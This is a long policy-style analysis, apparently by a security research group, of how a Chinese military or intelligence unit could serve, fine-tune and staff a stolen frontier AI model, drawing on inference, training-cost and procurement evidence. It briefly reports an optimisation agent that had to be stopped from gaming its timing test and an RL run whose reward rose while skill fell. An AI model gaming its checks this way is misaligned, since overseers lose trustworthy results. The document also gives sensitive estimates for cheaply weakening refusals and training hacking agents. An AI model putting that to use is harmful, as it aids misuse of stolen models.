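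One person can get a model to produce text on an Ascend chip. In *ds4-ascend*, a programmer called donge adapted a heavily compressed V4-Flash to an older Ascend chip and got it to write "Hello! How can I assist you today". The accompanying notes do not claim that it works with long texts, several requests at once or a server, and they warn against using the code to load other model files. Huawei's tuning guide for the same type of card, written for a 70-billion-parameter model, describes performance without further work as "suboptimal".

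DeepSeek's commercial service is at the other extreme. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) gives figures from two hours of live traffic for V4.1-Flash on Ascend 950s. Requests averaged about 98,000 input tokens, the median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and each answer then arrived at about 138 tokens per second. These speeds relied on a cache that held 97.2% of the input. The figures show that Ascend chips can run a demanding service, at least for a fairly small model whose own developer writes the software.

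### Errors that are easy to miss

Companies that host other developers' open-weight models have nearly everything a thief might lack, yet they still make mistakes. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes complaints about the test scores of its Kimi K2 Thinking model. Many came from people using the wrong randomness settings, but Moonshot also compared its own service with various outside hosts and found widespread differences in the results.

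In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer compares the same model on Moonshot's service and on vLLM. On a standard set of 4,000 requests, the model completed 1,286 tool calls on Moonshot's service and 218 on vLLM. The biggest cause was that vLLM left out the marker for the start of the model's answer, so the model often continued the user's text instead of answering. vLLM also garbled empty messages in the conversation history and rejected tool calls whose labels differed slightly from the official pattern.

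After Moonshot's team helped find the causes and changed the model's published files, vLLM completed about 1,000 calls. Hundreds of others still failed, in some cases because the model tried to use tools that were not available in that request. Moonshot's own service prevents this with an extra program and also relabels old tool calls before the model sees them, but neither safeguard is part of the weights.

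Moonshot now publishes tests for outside hosts. One checks tool calls by sending a host the official requests and comparing its responses with Moonshot's own, as EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* explains. Another makes the model write very long answers, to catch faults in the KV cache and damage from compression that short tests miss. A full evaluation needs little computing, having taken about 15 hours on two H20 nodes. The correct results are more valuable, and for a stolen model that its developer has not yet released, there may be none to compare with.

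Even developers can miss faults in their own models. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had become worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarizes the three faults the company found. One sent requests to the wrong servers and affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. Another, a wrong setting on servers with Google's chips, corrupted some output. The third, in the program that translates code into instructions for those chips, affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. The causes were harder to find because Anthropic was running its models on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and the symptoms differed among them.

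Anthropic admitted that the problems with Claude's quality had gone unnoticed internally for too long, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Anthropic had a vast number of users who could complain, while a secret unit might have only a few dozen, who would never have seen the model working properly.

How much such errors matter depends on the job. An analyst who wants the gist of a foreign document can still use a slightly worse translation. An agent that searches software for flaws may call tools hundreds of times in a row, and if many of those calls fail, it will achieve much less than the developer's own version. The unit might then conclude that the model is overrated.

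### Whether open engines and coding agents remove the obstacle

Most of this software is free, and AI can increasingly write the rest. DeepSeek's December release is the strongest evidence that the software is free, because it lets others copy what a leading company learned from serving real customers on Ascend chips. But *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (科技日报, Science and Technology Daily, 2026) quotes Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at the government-linked CCID institute, as saying that DeepSeek has not fully published several systems, including those that share a KV cache among many machines, coordinate reading and writing on separate groups of chips, and balance the load between copies of the model. A small unit can do without these systems, but to run a cluster for 10,000 agents efficiently, engineers would have to build substitutes or take them from other open projects.

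The evidence on coding agents is mixed. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Experience* that agents can now write kernels well for mainstream chips but struggle with Ascend, because their training data contains very little Ascend code. Their own system compensates by searching a large collection of documentation and existing code for the chip. It scored 71.39 overall on 53 operations from the CANN-Bench test, which was 11.6% and 17.2% better than two more general methods. *CANN Bench* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, cites at least four other projects that use AI to write or improve Ascend kernels.

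These results suggest that part of the missing Ascend expertise is information an agent can look up. They do not measure how many weeks of work an agent would save, and getting single operations right is easier than getting a whole model right. Still, writing kernels suits AI well, because a computer can check each kernel against a slower version known to be correct. If the thief has the developer's code, agents could probably do much of the conversion to new chips, and AI has been improving quickly at this kind of work. Without the code, agents would have no correct version to check against, a problem human engineers would also face.

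A thief who has the developer's code, a model of fairly ordinary design and enough Nvidia chips therefore faces only a small obstacle. A competent team might have the model working within days or weeks. Anthropic already runs Claude on Nvidia hardware, for example, so some of its code would work on those chips. PLA engineers who already run DeepSeek's models would also have much of the software they need to run a stolen model of similar design.

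The work would take much longer for a thief who had only Ascend chips, no code and a model with an unfamiliar design. AMD needed nearly a month to get from one or two tokens per second to a useful speed, even though it had the reference code, a public model and the people who knew the chip best. Such a thief would probably need at least that long, and possibly several months, before a whole unit could rely on the model.

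## The computing cost of adapting a model

A stolen model contains nothing about the thief's own files, and it may be weak at the tasks that a military or intelligence unit cares about most. The unit can improve the model with little computing by changing its input, or with more computing by changing its weights. The computing needed to change the weights depends on how many of them the training adjusts, and on whether the training uses worked examples, scored attempts or a large body of ordinary text.

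### Instructions and documents

The method that takes the least computing is to put standing instructions at the start of every request and connect the model to a search program, which finds relevant documents and pastes them into the input. The documents and their index sit on ordinary disks, so the accelerators' only extra work is processing the added text. At the speeds LMSYS measured, a node of H20s processes 20,000 tokens of attached documents in about two to six seconds. The unit can use the documents it already has and needs no training data.

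This may be enough for translating messages full of known code names or answering questions about a stolen archive. It won't help much with skills that take practice, such as breaking into an unfamiliar network.

### Small add-on weights

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. Most of a model's weights form large tables of numbers, or matrices. For each matrix W that engineers want to adjust, they add two thin matrices, A and B, whose product has the same shape as W:

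adjusted matrix = W + (α ÷ r) × B × A

The rank, r, sets how thin A and B are, and α scales the addition. A 7,168 × 7,168 matrix, as wide as V4-Pro's internal data, has 51 million weights. At rank 64, A and B together have 0.9 million, less than 2% as many. *TUDUM* (2026) describes using LoRA at this rank to train a 27-billion-parameter model to reason in Turkish on only four Nvidia H200s.

LoRA saves less memory on very large models. Fireworks AI, a company that trains and hosts models for others, points out that the whole frozen model still has to fit on the chips. LoRA also adds many parameters to a mixture-of-experts model, because every expert has its own matrices. *Optimizing Reinforcement Learning at Trillion-Parameter Scale* (Jiang, 2026) puts the addition at 32 billion parameters for Kimi K2, even at rank 32.

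Each training example pairs an input with a good answer. Suppose a unit has 100,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each and trains on the full set three times. LoRA takes about four operations per active parameter for each token, so V4-Pro would need about 59 quintillion operations. Sixteen H20s would finish in about 17 hours if each reached 40% of its 16-bit peak, or 60 trillion operations per second. Teaching the model a report format or weakening its refusals would take roughly this much computation. Writing or collecting good examples would probably take longer than the training.

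### Full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning can use the same examples but adjusts every weight, so the chips have to store several numbers for each weight. One is the gradient, which shows how the weight should change. Adam, the usual training method, adds two running averages to smooth those changes. Training also needs a more precise copy of each weight, because many adjustments are too small to register in 16 bits.

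A common rule of thumb puts the total at 16 bytes per parameter. Feng and Bertoncini (2026), in *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3*, describe a slightly leaner setup at their company, Applied Compute:

| Stored for each parameter | Rule of thumb | Kimi K3 setup |
|---|---|---|
| Working weight | 2 bytes | 2 bytes |
| Gradient | 2 bytes | 4 bytes |
| Precise copy of the weight | 4 bytes | 4 bytes |
| Adam's two averages | 8 bytes | 4 bytes |
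| Total | 16 bytes | 14 bytes |

For a model the size of V4-Pro, the rule gives:

1.6 trillion parameters × 16 bytes = 25.6 terabytes

25.6 terabytes ÷ 141 gigabytes = 182 chips

That is 23 nodes of H20s for a model whose 4-bit weights fit on one node. The count also leaves out memory for activations, the intermediate results that the chips save while working forward through the network and need again when they work backward. With about 100,000 tokens per chip, one type of operation in Kimi K3 used more than 100 gigabytes on each chip until Feng and Bertoncini rewrote it.

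According to Jiang's figures, training all 1.04 trillion parameters of Kimi K2 took at least 256 Nvidia A100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each, even with texts of only 4,000 tokens. The rule alone gives 208. With the same margin over the rule's estimate, V4-Pro would need about 225 H20s.

A unit with fewer chips could move some of this into ordinary server memory, as Applied Compute does. If each node has 2 terabytes of that memory, moving 12 of the 16 bytes there would cut the requirement to about ten nodes, but training would be slower. Storage is also a burden, because a saved copy of Kimi K3's training state takes up 28 terabytes. At the speed Feng and Bertoncini first got from their shared storage, writing one copy would have taken 75 to 90 minutes.

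### ChatBIT and other early military models

The best-known example of a PLA-linked team adapting an American model is tiny by comparison. *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced ChatBIT, a model for answering questions about military intelligence from public sources. The team fine-tuned LLaMA-13B, a Meta model with 13 billion parameters, on about 100,000 dialogue records it had collected online. Two of the six authors worked at the Academy of Military Science, and the others at Beijing Institute of Technology and Minzu University of China.

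ChatBIT beat Vicuna-13B, another model based on Llama, by 1.6 to 3.2 points on four measures of how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer. A model can score well on these measures by learning the right vocabulary, so the higher scores are weak evidence of better analysis.

Even full fine-tuning of a model this size takes only 208 gigabytes of memory, not counting activations. That would fit on two of the larger H20s, but V4-Pro has 123 times as many parameters.

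*PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) describes other projects from the same period. Researchers at the state aircraft maker AVIC used Llama 2 to choose radar-jamming settings in a simulation. A team at the arms manufacturer NORINCO worked on training the 70-billion-parameter version for simulated battles. At 16 bytes per parameter, training that version needs 1.1 terabytes of memory, about as much as one node of H20s has.

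These projects show that military-linked researchers knew the basic methods, including LoRA, by 2024. They are weak evidence of whether the same institutions could train a model with more than a trillion parameters, which must be spread across dozens or hundreds of chips.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning starts from tasks without worked answers. The model attempts each one several times, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. GRPO, a method that DeepSeek introduced, judges each attempt against the others at the same task. In its simplest form:

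advantage = score of the attempt − average score of its group

The unit therefore doesn't need anyone to write example answers, but it does need tasks that a program can score reliably. A cyber unit may be well placed to create them, because a practice network can register whether an attacker got in. Poor scoring can make a model worse. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an experiment in which the model's reward kept rising while its performance on programming problems fell.

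A running copy of the model has to generate all these attempts. Most large projects therefore use two groups of chips, one to generate attempts and one to train on them, and send the updated weights back to the first group after each step. Generation is usually the bottleneck, according to Prime Intellect's *RL at 1T Scale*, which describes training GLM-5, a Chinese model with roughly 800 billion parameters, on 28 nodes of H200s. Some attempts at long coding tasks took hours.

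*Glasseek* (2026) reports the GPU time for both kinds of training on the same small model, with 9 billion parameters. Learning from examples took about 240 GPU-hours, while reinforcement learning took about 1,536, although it covered only 100 steps with 128 attempts each.

The best public figures on the cost of adapting a large model are DeepSeek's own for R1, which has 671 billion parameters. The company used 512 Nvidia H800s for about 198 hours to train a first version, R1-Zero, and for about 80 hours to train R1 itself. Preparing training examples took another 5,000 GPU-hours, bringing the total to 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour. That total excludes salaries, earlier experiments on a smaller model, and the base model, which cost far more.

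The 225 H20s that could hold V4-Pro for training would take about a month to do 147,000 GPU-hours of work. But an H20 has about a seventh of an H800's peak arithmetic speed, so the parts limited by arithmetic speed could take up to seven times as long. Generating the attempts would slow down much less, because it depends mostly on memory speed.

Reinforcement learning takes much less compute when combined with LoRA. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) reports a 12-hour run on 64 Nvidia GB300s, or 768 GPU-hours. The generation and training software took turns on the same chips because both would not have fit in memory at once. Generation needed up to about 240 gigabytes per chip, so the same setup would need around 110 H20s just to have enough memory. After training, the model solved 23 of 30 competition problems, up from 13. However, LMSYS cut off every answer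 at 4,096 tokens and counted unfinished ones as wrong, so some of the gain may come from the model learning to finish sooner.

Other teams have used even less hardware. Patronus AI's *Getting GLM-5.2 NVFP4 Post-Training Off the Ground* describes training a 744-billion-parameter model on two nodes of Nvidia B200s, one for each half of the job. A SphereLab team at the Chinese University of Hong Kong reports stable runs on V4-Pro with a single B200 node, using its free training program *Orbit*. A stable run is one that doesn't break down, which is much easier to achieve than making the model better at something.

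The length and number of attempts matter more than whether the model fits. The Kimi K3 run produced fewer than 4,000 attempts, or at most 16 million tokens. The legal software company Harvey trained the same model to do lawyers' work, and each attempt took more than 50 turns and 100,000 generated tokens. Fireworks AI, which supplied the platform, says there were tens of thousands of attempts for each saved version of the model. At 100,000 tokens each, 20,000 attempts would total 2 billion tokens. Generating those tokens alone would take 48 H20s a full day at the speed LMSYS measured for V4-Pro with long texts, and Harvey had to repeat the process for many versions to keep improving the model.

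Reinforcement learning is also fragile, so a unit should expect to spend computing time on failed runs. One program generates the model's attempts and another trains on them, and the two calculate slightly different numbers. In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny difference can send a token to another expert. Jiang gives the example of two experts that score 0.501 and 0.499 in one program but 0.498 and 0.502 in the other, so each program picks a different expert. Training then adjusts weights that had no part in the attempt. The usual remedy is to record which experts the model used and make the training program use them too. Patronus AI had a different problem, in which several chips loaded the add-on weights for the wrong experts without reporting an error.

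### Continued pretraining and Composer 2

Continued pretraining resumes the developer's original kind of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. It can add knowledge that a few thousand examples could not, such as the contents of a huge technical archive. It needs the same memory as full fine-tuning but far more text. The computation grows with the amount:

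operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

*Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on up to 50 billion tokens at this stage, roughly the contents of 400,000 books. It used 64 Nvidia H100s, compared with 16 for each later stage of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Training V4-Pro on the same amount of text would take 225 H20s about 13 days at 40% of their peak speed. Training it on a trillion tokens would take more than eight months.

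The closest public parallel to a state body adapting a stolen model is Composer 2, a programming model from the American company Cursor. Cursor started from Moonshot's model Kimi K2.5, as Moonshot confirmed in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor continued the model's pretraining on a large collection of text, mostly code, then used reinforcement learning to adjust all its weights.

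The model's score on Cursor's own test of programming tasks rose from 36.0 to 61.3, slightly above that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The gains on public tests were smaller, for example from 65.1 to 73.7 on one that covers several programming languages.

Cursor has not published how many chips it used, but the project was clearly large. The training job used accelerators in three regions and ordinary processors in four. Each attempt needed its own virtual computer, and Cursor's system can manage hundreds of thousands of these per cluster. Fireworks AI ran the copies of the model that generated attempts, in the United States and Europe. The report lists 54 contributors. For the next version, Composer 2.5, Cursor said that 85% of the computing went into additional training and reinforcement learning. If the other 15% is Moonshot's original training, Cursor used nearly six times as much computing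 as Moonshot did.

Cursor also had advantages that a thief would lack. It chose a base model that suited its software, could discuss problems openly with outside engineers, and could build tests from recordings of its own programmers' work. A thief might have only a compressed version of the weights.

### What a small unit could do alone

A unit with the 48 H20s from the daily-service example could use instructions and document search immediately. It could also fine-tune a model the size of V4-Pro with LoRA if its analysts could spare two or three nodes for a few days. Together, these methods would cover most of what the unit needs for translation, sorting documents and writing reports.

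Such a unit could probably also do some reinforcement learning with LoRA, if the tasks were short and easy to score. Training an agent to work through long intrusions would be much harder. Each round could occupy all the unit's chips for a day or more, and the unit would need many rounds, some of which would fail.

Six nodes are not enough for full fine-tuning, but the unit could train a smaller model on the stolen model's answers. DeepSeek fine-tuned open models of up to 70 billion parameters this way, using 800,000 examples from R1. Those examples contain about 4.3 billion tokens, which 48 H20s running V4-Pro could generate in about a day and a half at LMSYS's best speed for short texts. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on them would take another seven to ten days. The smaller model would lose some of the original's ability, but it would run on a single node, and the unit could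 retrain it whenever it wanted.

A project like Composer 2 needs at least hundreds of accelerators, many ordinary servers and months of work. Even Cursor and Harvey, which had legal access to the weights and could buy the best chips, relied on another company for part of the job.

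## The engineers who run and adapt large models

Cursor and Harvey got from Fireworks AI, among other things, the experience of engineers who had run large training jobs. A state body with a stolen model needs such engineers too. How many it needs and how hard they are to find depend on the task, because "machine-learning talent" covers several kinds of work, and few people do all of them equally well.

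### Five jobs

Cluster operators install the nodes, replace failed parts and keep the network and cooling working. The job resembles other data-center work, so someone who has looked after a supercomputer or a company's servers can learn it fairly quickly.

Kernel engineers are probably the hardest to find. In *SLAI T-Rex*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute describe how they trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. They recorded a single training step and found more than 200,000 separate operations. V4's unusual attention design took about a quarter of the computing time, and for most of that time the chips' arithmetic units sat idle while data moved. Few programmers would know how to find such a problem, let alone fix it.

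Serving engineers set up the inference engine and keep the model responding when many people use it at once. Post-training researchers adapt the model by choosing a training method, producing examples or scored tasks, and watching for training runs that are going wrong. Recognizing a bad run depends largely on having seen one before.

Evaluators test whether the model works properly and how well it does the unit's tasks. Some need to understand how models fail, but others mainly need to know the subject. An experienced hacker is a better judge of a model's hacking than most machine-learning researchers, so a cyber unit already employs some of the evaluators it needs.

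### Team sizes

Developers rarely publish staffing figures, so the best evidence is the lists of names on their papers. These lists are a rough guide because they can include people who helped only briefly and leave out the staff who run the data center.

At the low end, one programmer got a compressed version of V4-Flash to write a sentence on an Ascend chip. LMSYS credits 25 people with preparing SGLang for V4's release, and Cursor lists 54 contributors to Composer 2.

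The Shenzhen project is the closest match to a state body adapting a stolen model on Chinese chips, because the institute retrained all the weights of V4-Pro, a model it had not built. Li and colleagues list 24 core contributors, 37 other contributors and four project leaders. The team started with published training settings that used 11.67% of the chips' peak arithmetic speed, and raised this to 34.22%. It also trained the model to turn descriptions of practical problems, such as scheduling and transport, into mathematics that a computer can solve. V4-Pro's average score on tests of this skill rose from 70.16% to 77.33%. The team first worked out its training methods on the smaller V4-Flash. A thief with only the large model would need far more chips for its experiments.

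Companies that build frontier models from scratch employ more people. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, count 148 people whom DeepSeek credited with research and engineering on its V3 model. *DeepSeek-V4* lists about 270. Far fewer people lead the work. DeepSeek named 18 of R1's 194 contributors as core contributors. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report*, which describes a programming model, name eight of the 38 authors as core contributors.

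The numbers below are rough estimates based on these teams. They assume that the thief has the developer's code or that the model has a familiar design.

| Job | Examining the model | Daily service for 500 people | Heavy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster operators | 1 | 2–4 | 10–20 |
| Kernel engineers | 0–1 | 1–3 | 5–15 |
| Serving engineers | 1–2 | 3–5 | 10–15 |
| Post-training researchers | 0–1 | 1–2 | 15–30 |
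| Evaluators | 1–2 | 2–3 | 5–10 |
| Total | 3–7 | 9–17 | 45–90 |

The middle column assumes that people use the model mainly during office hours. A week has 168 hours, so keeping even one engineer on duty at all times would take four or five people. The last column covers both retraining the whole model and serving thousands of agents.

A thief with only Ascend chips, no code and an unfamiliar model design would need extra kernel and serving engineers at the start. Judging by the SGLang team, it might need 10 to 25 of them, perhaps for several months.

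### Where these engineers work in China

DeepSeek's staff are the best-studied group. Zegart and Johnston used OpenAlex, a public catalog of research papers, to trace the careers of people named on the company's first five papers. Their June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution at Stanford University covers seven papers and 356 people. Of the 271 whose affiliations they could find, 145 (53.5%) had spent their entire recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Thirty-one people are named on all seven papers.

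In the original study, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and its institutes accounted for 53 of the researchers, Peking University for 21 and Tsinghua University for 16. The PLA could look for recruits at the same institutions. Someone who has never worked abroad is presumably also easier to clear for secret work.

The career data probably contain errors. Zegart and Johnston list Boston Children's Hospital and several American universities among the current employers of DeepSeek's authors. It seems more likely that the catalog includes records of other people with the same names. If so, the share of authors who have worked only in China may be higher than 53.5%.

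Fewer top Chinese researchers return from the United States than DeepSeek's staff might suggest. In the Hoover Institution update, 70.3% of the researchers who had moved between countries ended up in China, but the update counted only people who had contributed to DeepSeek's papers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, followed 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who were at American institutions in 2019. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions and ten had left for Chinese companies or universities.

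### Pay and shortages at companies

Headhunters in China were struggling to fill AI jobs in February 2025, according to *China faces talent shortage amid DeepSeek-fuelled AI jobs surge* (Ng and Lim, 2025). One said new PhD graduates could earn 800,000 to 1 million yuan a year (about $110,000 to $140,000). AI engineers earned around 380,000 yuan on average. DeepSeek reportedly offered researchers up to 1.54 million yuan, and the headhunter had seen offers of 10 to 20 million yuan for the best people.

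Companies also hire staff from one another. Luo Fuli, a core researcher at DeepSeek, moved to the electronics company Xiaomi, reportedly for tens of millions of yuan a year. *DeepSeek-V4* marks ten of its roughly 270 researchers and engineers as having left, including Daya Guo, a core contributor to R1. By September 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* marked at least two more who were still on the team for V4. That is not a high rate, but a unit with only two kernel engineers would struggle if one left.

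Ng and Lim cite a McKinsey forecast that China will need six million AI professionals by 2030 but have only a third of that number. Such a broad count doesn't help much in judging whether a military unit could find 15 people.

The shortage also varies by job. At a job fair in Shenzhen, the reporters met a 41-year-old who had headed the engineering department of an American server maker. He was looking for work because the company had left China amid the chip restrictions. The PLA would probably find it easier to hire a cluster operator with that background than a kernel engineer.

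### The PLA's own specialists

PLA writers complain more about officers who don't understand AI than about a lack of engineers. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 articles from PLA-related journals and newspapers for RAND's *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*. The main personnel problem they found was poor "AI literacy" among commanders and other users, who need to ask a model suitable questions and understand its limits. PLA writers propose a standard curriculum, a library of training cases and better incentives for talented people. Their technical complaints are mostly about scarce real-world data and algorithms that perform poorly without it.

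This does not prove that the PLA has enough engineers. Wang and colleagues could read only the abstracts of some articles, and they warn that Chinese news media may leave out sensitive weaknesses. Most of the articles discuss using AI in weapons, command and logistics rather than running large models. *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Nouwens, 2025) does list a lack of talent among the significant obstacles to AI-assisted command. Wang and colleagues think the PLA is "highly likely" to deal with its shortage of AI literacy through outsourcing or outside training.

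The PLA trains many technical officers at its own universities. In June 2025 it turned one of NUDT's colleges into a separate university for the Information Support Force, the branch that runs military networks. According to Wang and colleagues, the new university offers ten majors, including big data, and will train future technical officers. The PLA also hires civilian employees for technical posts.

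For more junior posts, the PLA recruits non-commissioned officers, the career soldiers who rank below officers, directly from civilian colleges after technical training there. *The Technical Backbone*, by the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research center, describes this recruitment as part of an effort to turn non-commissioned officers into a corps of technical specialists. The 2025 recruitment plan includes a quota for the Cyberspace Force. Such recruits could learn to operate a cluster, but the program is unlikely to produce many kernel engineers or post-training researchers.

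Those specialists would be expensive by military standards. Seventeen people at a million yuan each would cost about $2.4 million a year, which is trivial for a state. But military pay usually depends on rank and length of service, and a brilliant new graduate has little of either. On the other hand, an officer can't leave for a better offer as easily as an engineer at DeepSeek.

Some people in the PLA already have relevant experience. Haver (2025) judges in *Artificial Eyes*, a report for the security company Recorded Future, that the PLA very likely adopted DeepSeek's models quickly in early 2025. But the evidence that it uses them for intelligence comes from a defense contractor that claimed to have supplied such a system, so it is unclear how much of the engineering the PLA did itself. Even for ChatBIT, a far smaller model, four of the paper's six authors came from civilian universities.

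Haver also describes a 2023 article in which researchers at the Academy of Military Science point out that state secrets are difficult to use as training data. A kernel engineer can practice on an open-weight model without seeing anything secret, but someone who trains a model on intercepted messages has to be able to read them, or at least check what the model learned from them. Post-training is therefore one of the jobs for which a unit most needs its own cleared staff.

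All these studies are about the military, so they cannot settle whether the MSS has the people it would need.

### Whether engineers are scarcer than chips

Zegart and Johnston argue that export controls and investment in computing cannot by themselves preserve America's lead in AI, because China can now train excellent researchers at home. Their study is about a company that develops new models, which a thief does not have to do, so it does not show that people also matter more than chips for running a stolen model. Zeng Xiangquan, who heads an employment research institute at Renmin University, told Ng and Lim that China might close its AI talent gap in five to ten years. Zeng saw data and computing power as the real long-term problems.

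Up to a point, a unit can make up for weaker engineers with more chips. Without tuning like LMSYS's, it might need 100 to 150 H20s instead of 48 to serve its 500 analysts, but a state could still afford them. More chips would not help if the model gave subtly wrong answers.

AI agents can also do some of the work. Li and colleagues built one that speeds up kernels for Ascend chips. The agent changes the code, checks that the results are still correct, and times the new version on a real chip. It keeps a change only if the kernel becomes at least 2% faster, and returns to an earlier version when it gets stuck. But the agent has to start from a kernel that already works, and people have to supply the test for correct results. The team also had to forbid it from moving calculations out of the timed part of the test, which would have made a kernel look faster than it was. A unit with such an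 agent would still need kernel engineers, but might manage with one or two instead of five.

Agents also help with more ordinary programming. *DeepSeek-V4* reports a survey of 85 DeepSeek developers and researchers, all of whom used V4-Pro in their daily work. 52% said it was ready to be their main coding model and 39% leaned toward yes, although respondents complained that it made trivial mistakes and misread instructions. On 30 difficult tasks from the company's engineers, the model succeeded 67% of the time. A PLA unit can download V4-Pro and run it on an isolated network, so it can use agents without revealing the theft to an outside company. Once one copy of the stolen model works, even slowly, the unit can also use it to help with the rest of the job.

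The PLA should have little trouble finding the people and chips to examine a stolen model. To run one as a daily service, a unit may well find engineers harder to get than chips. It could buy six nodes in one order, but finding 10 or 15 people with the right mix of skills would take longer, and the model would lose value in the meantime as newer ones came out. A unit that already runs DeepSeek's models for its analysts would have most of the team before the theft.

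To run a stolen model for heavy use, China as a whole would have less trouble finding engineers than finding thousands of good accelerators. DeepSeek alone has at least three times as many researchers and engineers as the job would take, and the Shenzhen institute put together a team of 65 to retrain a model it had not built. But few of these people are likely to be in hacking units, so a unit that wanted to do the work itself would have to persuade dozens of them to leave companies that can pay far more.

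## What Chinese military and intelligence units own

A hacking unit that can't recruit dozens of engineers might still have enough chips to run a stolen model on a small scale. The PLA advertises many of its equipment purchases, so outsiders know something about the accelerators its units have tried to buy. They know much less about which ones were delivered, and even less about the accelerators the MSS has.

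### How military tenders work

A unit that needs equipment posts a request for proposals on the PLA's procurement website. Companies submit bids, and the unit may later announce the winner and the price. If the bidding fails, the unit can post the request again on different terms.

Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) drew on more than 9,000 AI-related PLA procurement requests from 2023 and 2024 in *China's Military AI Wish List*, a CSET report. They think the PLA publishes such detailed requests to reach commercial companies that it has not bought from before. None of the requests was for a major weapon, and most had small budgets and short timelines, often three to six months, which suggests experiments rather than finished systems.

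The collection contains nothing classified and does not show whether the PLA adopted any of the systems it asked for. The requests are no longer online, and Probasco and colleagues do not cite individual documents, so other researchers cannot easily check their reading. Their study covers chips only briefly, because the team set most semiconductor requests aside for later work.

Public tenders are probably least complete for the units that matter most here, because a unit that wants to run a stolen American model has good reason to buy its chips secretly. But it could also use a public tender without revealing its purpose, since a server for the stolen model would look like a server for DeepSeek's models. It might not need a new server at all, because any server it has already bought for DeepSeek could hold a stolen model of similar size.

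Even published awards don't always state how many chips were ordered. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, an American nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, lists one award in which a government telecommunications institute ordered four Nvidia A100s. But in June 2026, the supercomputing center in Jinan announced that it was buying "one batch" of Nvidia graphics cards and desktop AI computers for 148,500 yuan (about $22,000), without giving a more specific quantity, according to Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026). The price shows that the batch was small, but not how many of each product it contained.

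### Requests for Nvidia chips

The A100 appears in 177 of WireScreen's records, more than any other model, although the United States banned its export to China in October 2022. The A800, a modified version that Nvidia could legally sell to China for about a year, appears in 70. The newer H100 appears in 58, and the H800, the version for China, in 17. These are counts of documents, each of which might concern anything from a single workstation to hundreds of servers.

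The buyers come from every major branch of the PLA. The New York Times reports that they include units that simulate nuclear explosions, plan war games and carry out cyberattacks. Among the services, the Cyberspace Force was the largest buyer of American AI technology.

WireScreen traced the orders to 374 suppliers. Some are well-known listed companies, but others have a single employee and exist only to bid for one blacklisted buyer. Some firms switched from trading food to distributing chips in a day. Costello (2026), in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, adds that American accelerators often appeared in records disguised as parts of "domestic" Chinese servers. Counting by server brand would therefore miss many Nvidia chips.

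CSET found hundreds of requests for advanced American AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. Most units wanted to own the chips, though a few asked to rent computing time. In May 2025, a PLA research laboratory requested sixteen H100s to study how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors, using a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters and an Alibaba model with 32 billion. Two months later, another request was for a server with H20s to run simulations.

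Some units asked for hardware to run a much larger model. Neowin's *China's military reportedly tried to acquire Nvidia chips for AI servers* summarizes a Business Insider review that found three requests for at least eight H20s, enough to run the full 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Another request was for four Nvidia RTX 6000 graphics cards for a decision-support system. Units that wanted H100s insisted on the original packaging and installation on site. They may have worried about getting used or fake chips, which would be reasonable with a supplier that sold food until recently.

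### The Cyberspace Force and the Jiangnan Institute

The orders from before April 2024 must have come from units that the Cyberspace Force later absorbed. In 2022, one of these units, in Guangdong province, awarded Sitonholy, then an official Nvidia partner, a 780,000-yuan contract (about $117,000) for "high-speed data processing accelerators". The Wire China could not establish whether Sitonholy delivered them. Later that year, a signals-intelligence unit in Nanjing included four Nvidia workstations in a contract for construction work.

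In January 2024, a Beijing unit of the force's predecessor asked for four servers with A100s. The servers had to support hashcat, a program that cracks passwords by rapidly checking guesses against a scrambled copy of the real password. Hashcat doesn't use AI, and its work is easy to divide among chips that barely communicate, so the request is weak evidence that the unit was running language models. The same servers could probably run one, though, if the links between their chips were fast enough. Costello, who wrote the WireScreen report, told The New York Times that the unit might also have wanted to train an AI system to hack.

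Two other procurements are closer to what a unit would need in order to improve a stolen model's hacking. In 2023, a cyber unit bought A100s and A800s along with security equipment from Cisco, Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet and Juniper, whose products protect many Western networks. WireScreen thinks the unit may have been building a range for practicing attacks. In March 2025, a military unit in Anhui province asked for a cyber range that could work with DeepSeek and other large models on tasks including "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". A range like this could supply the scored tasks for reinforcement learning.

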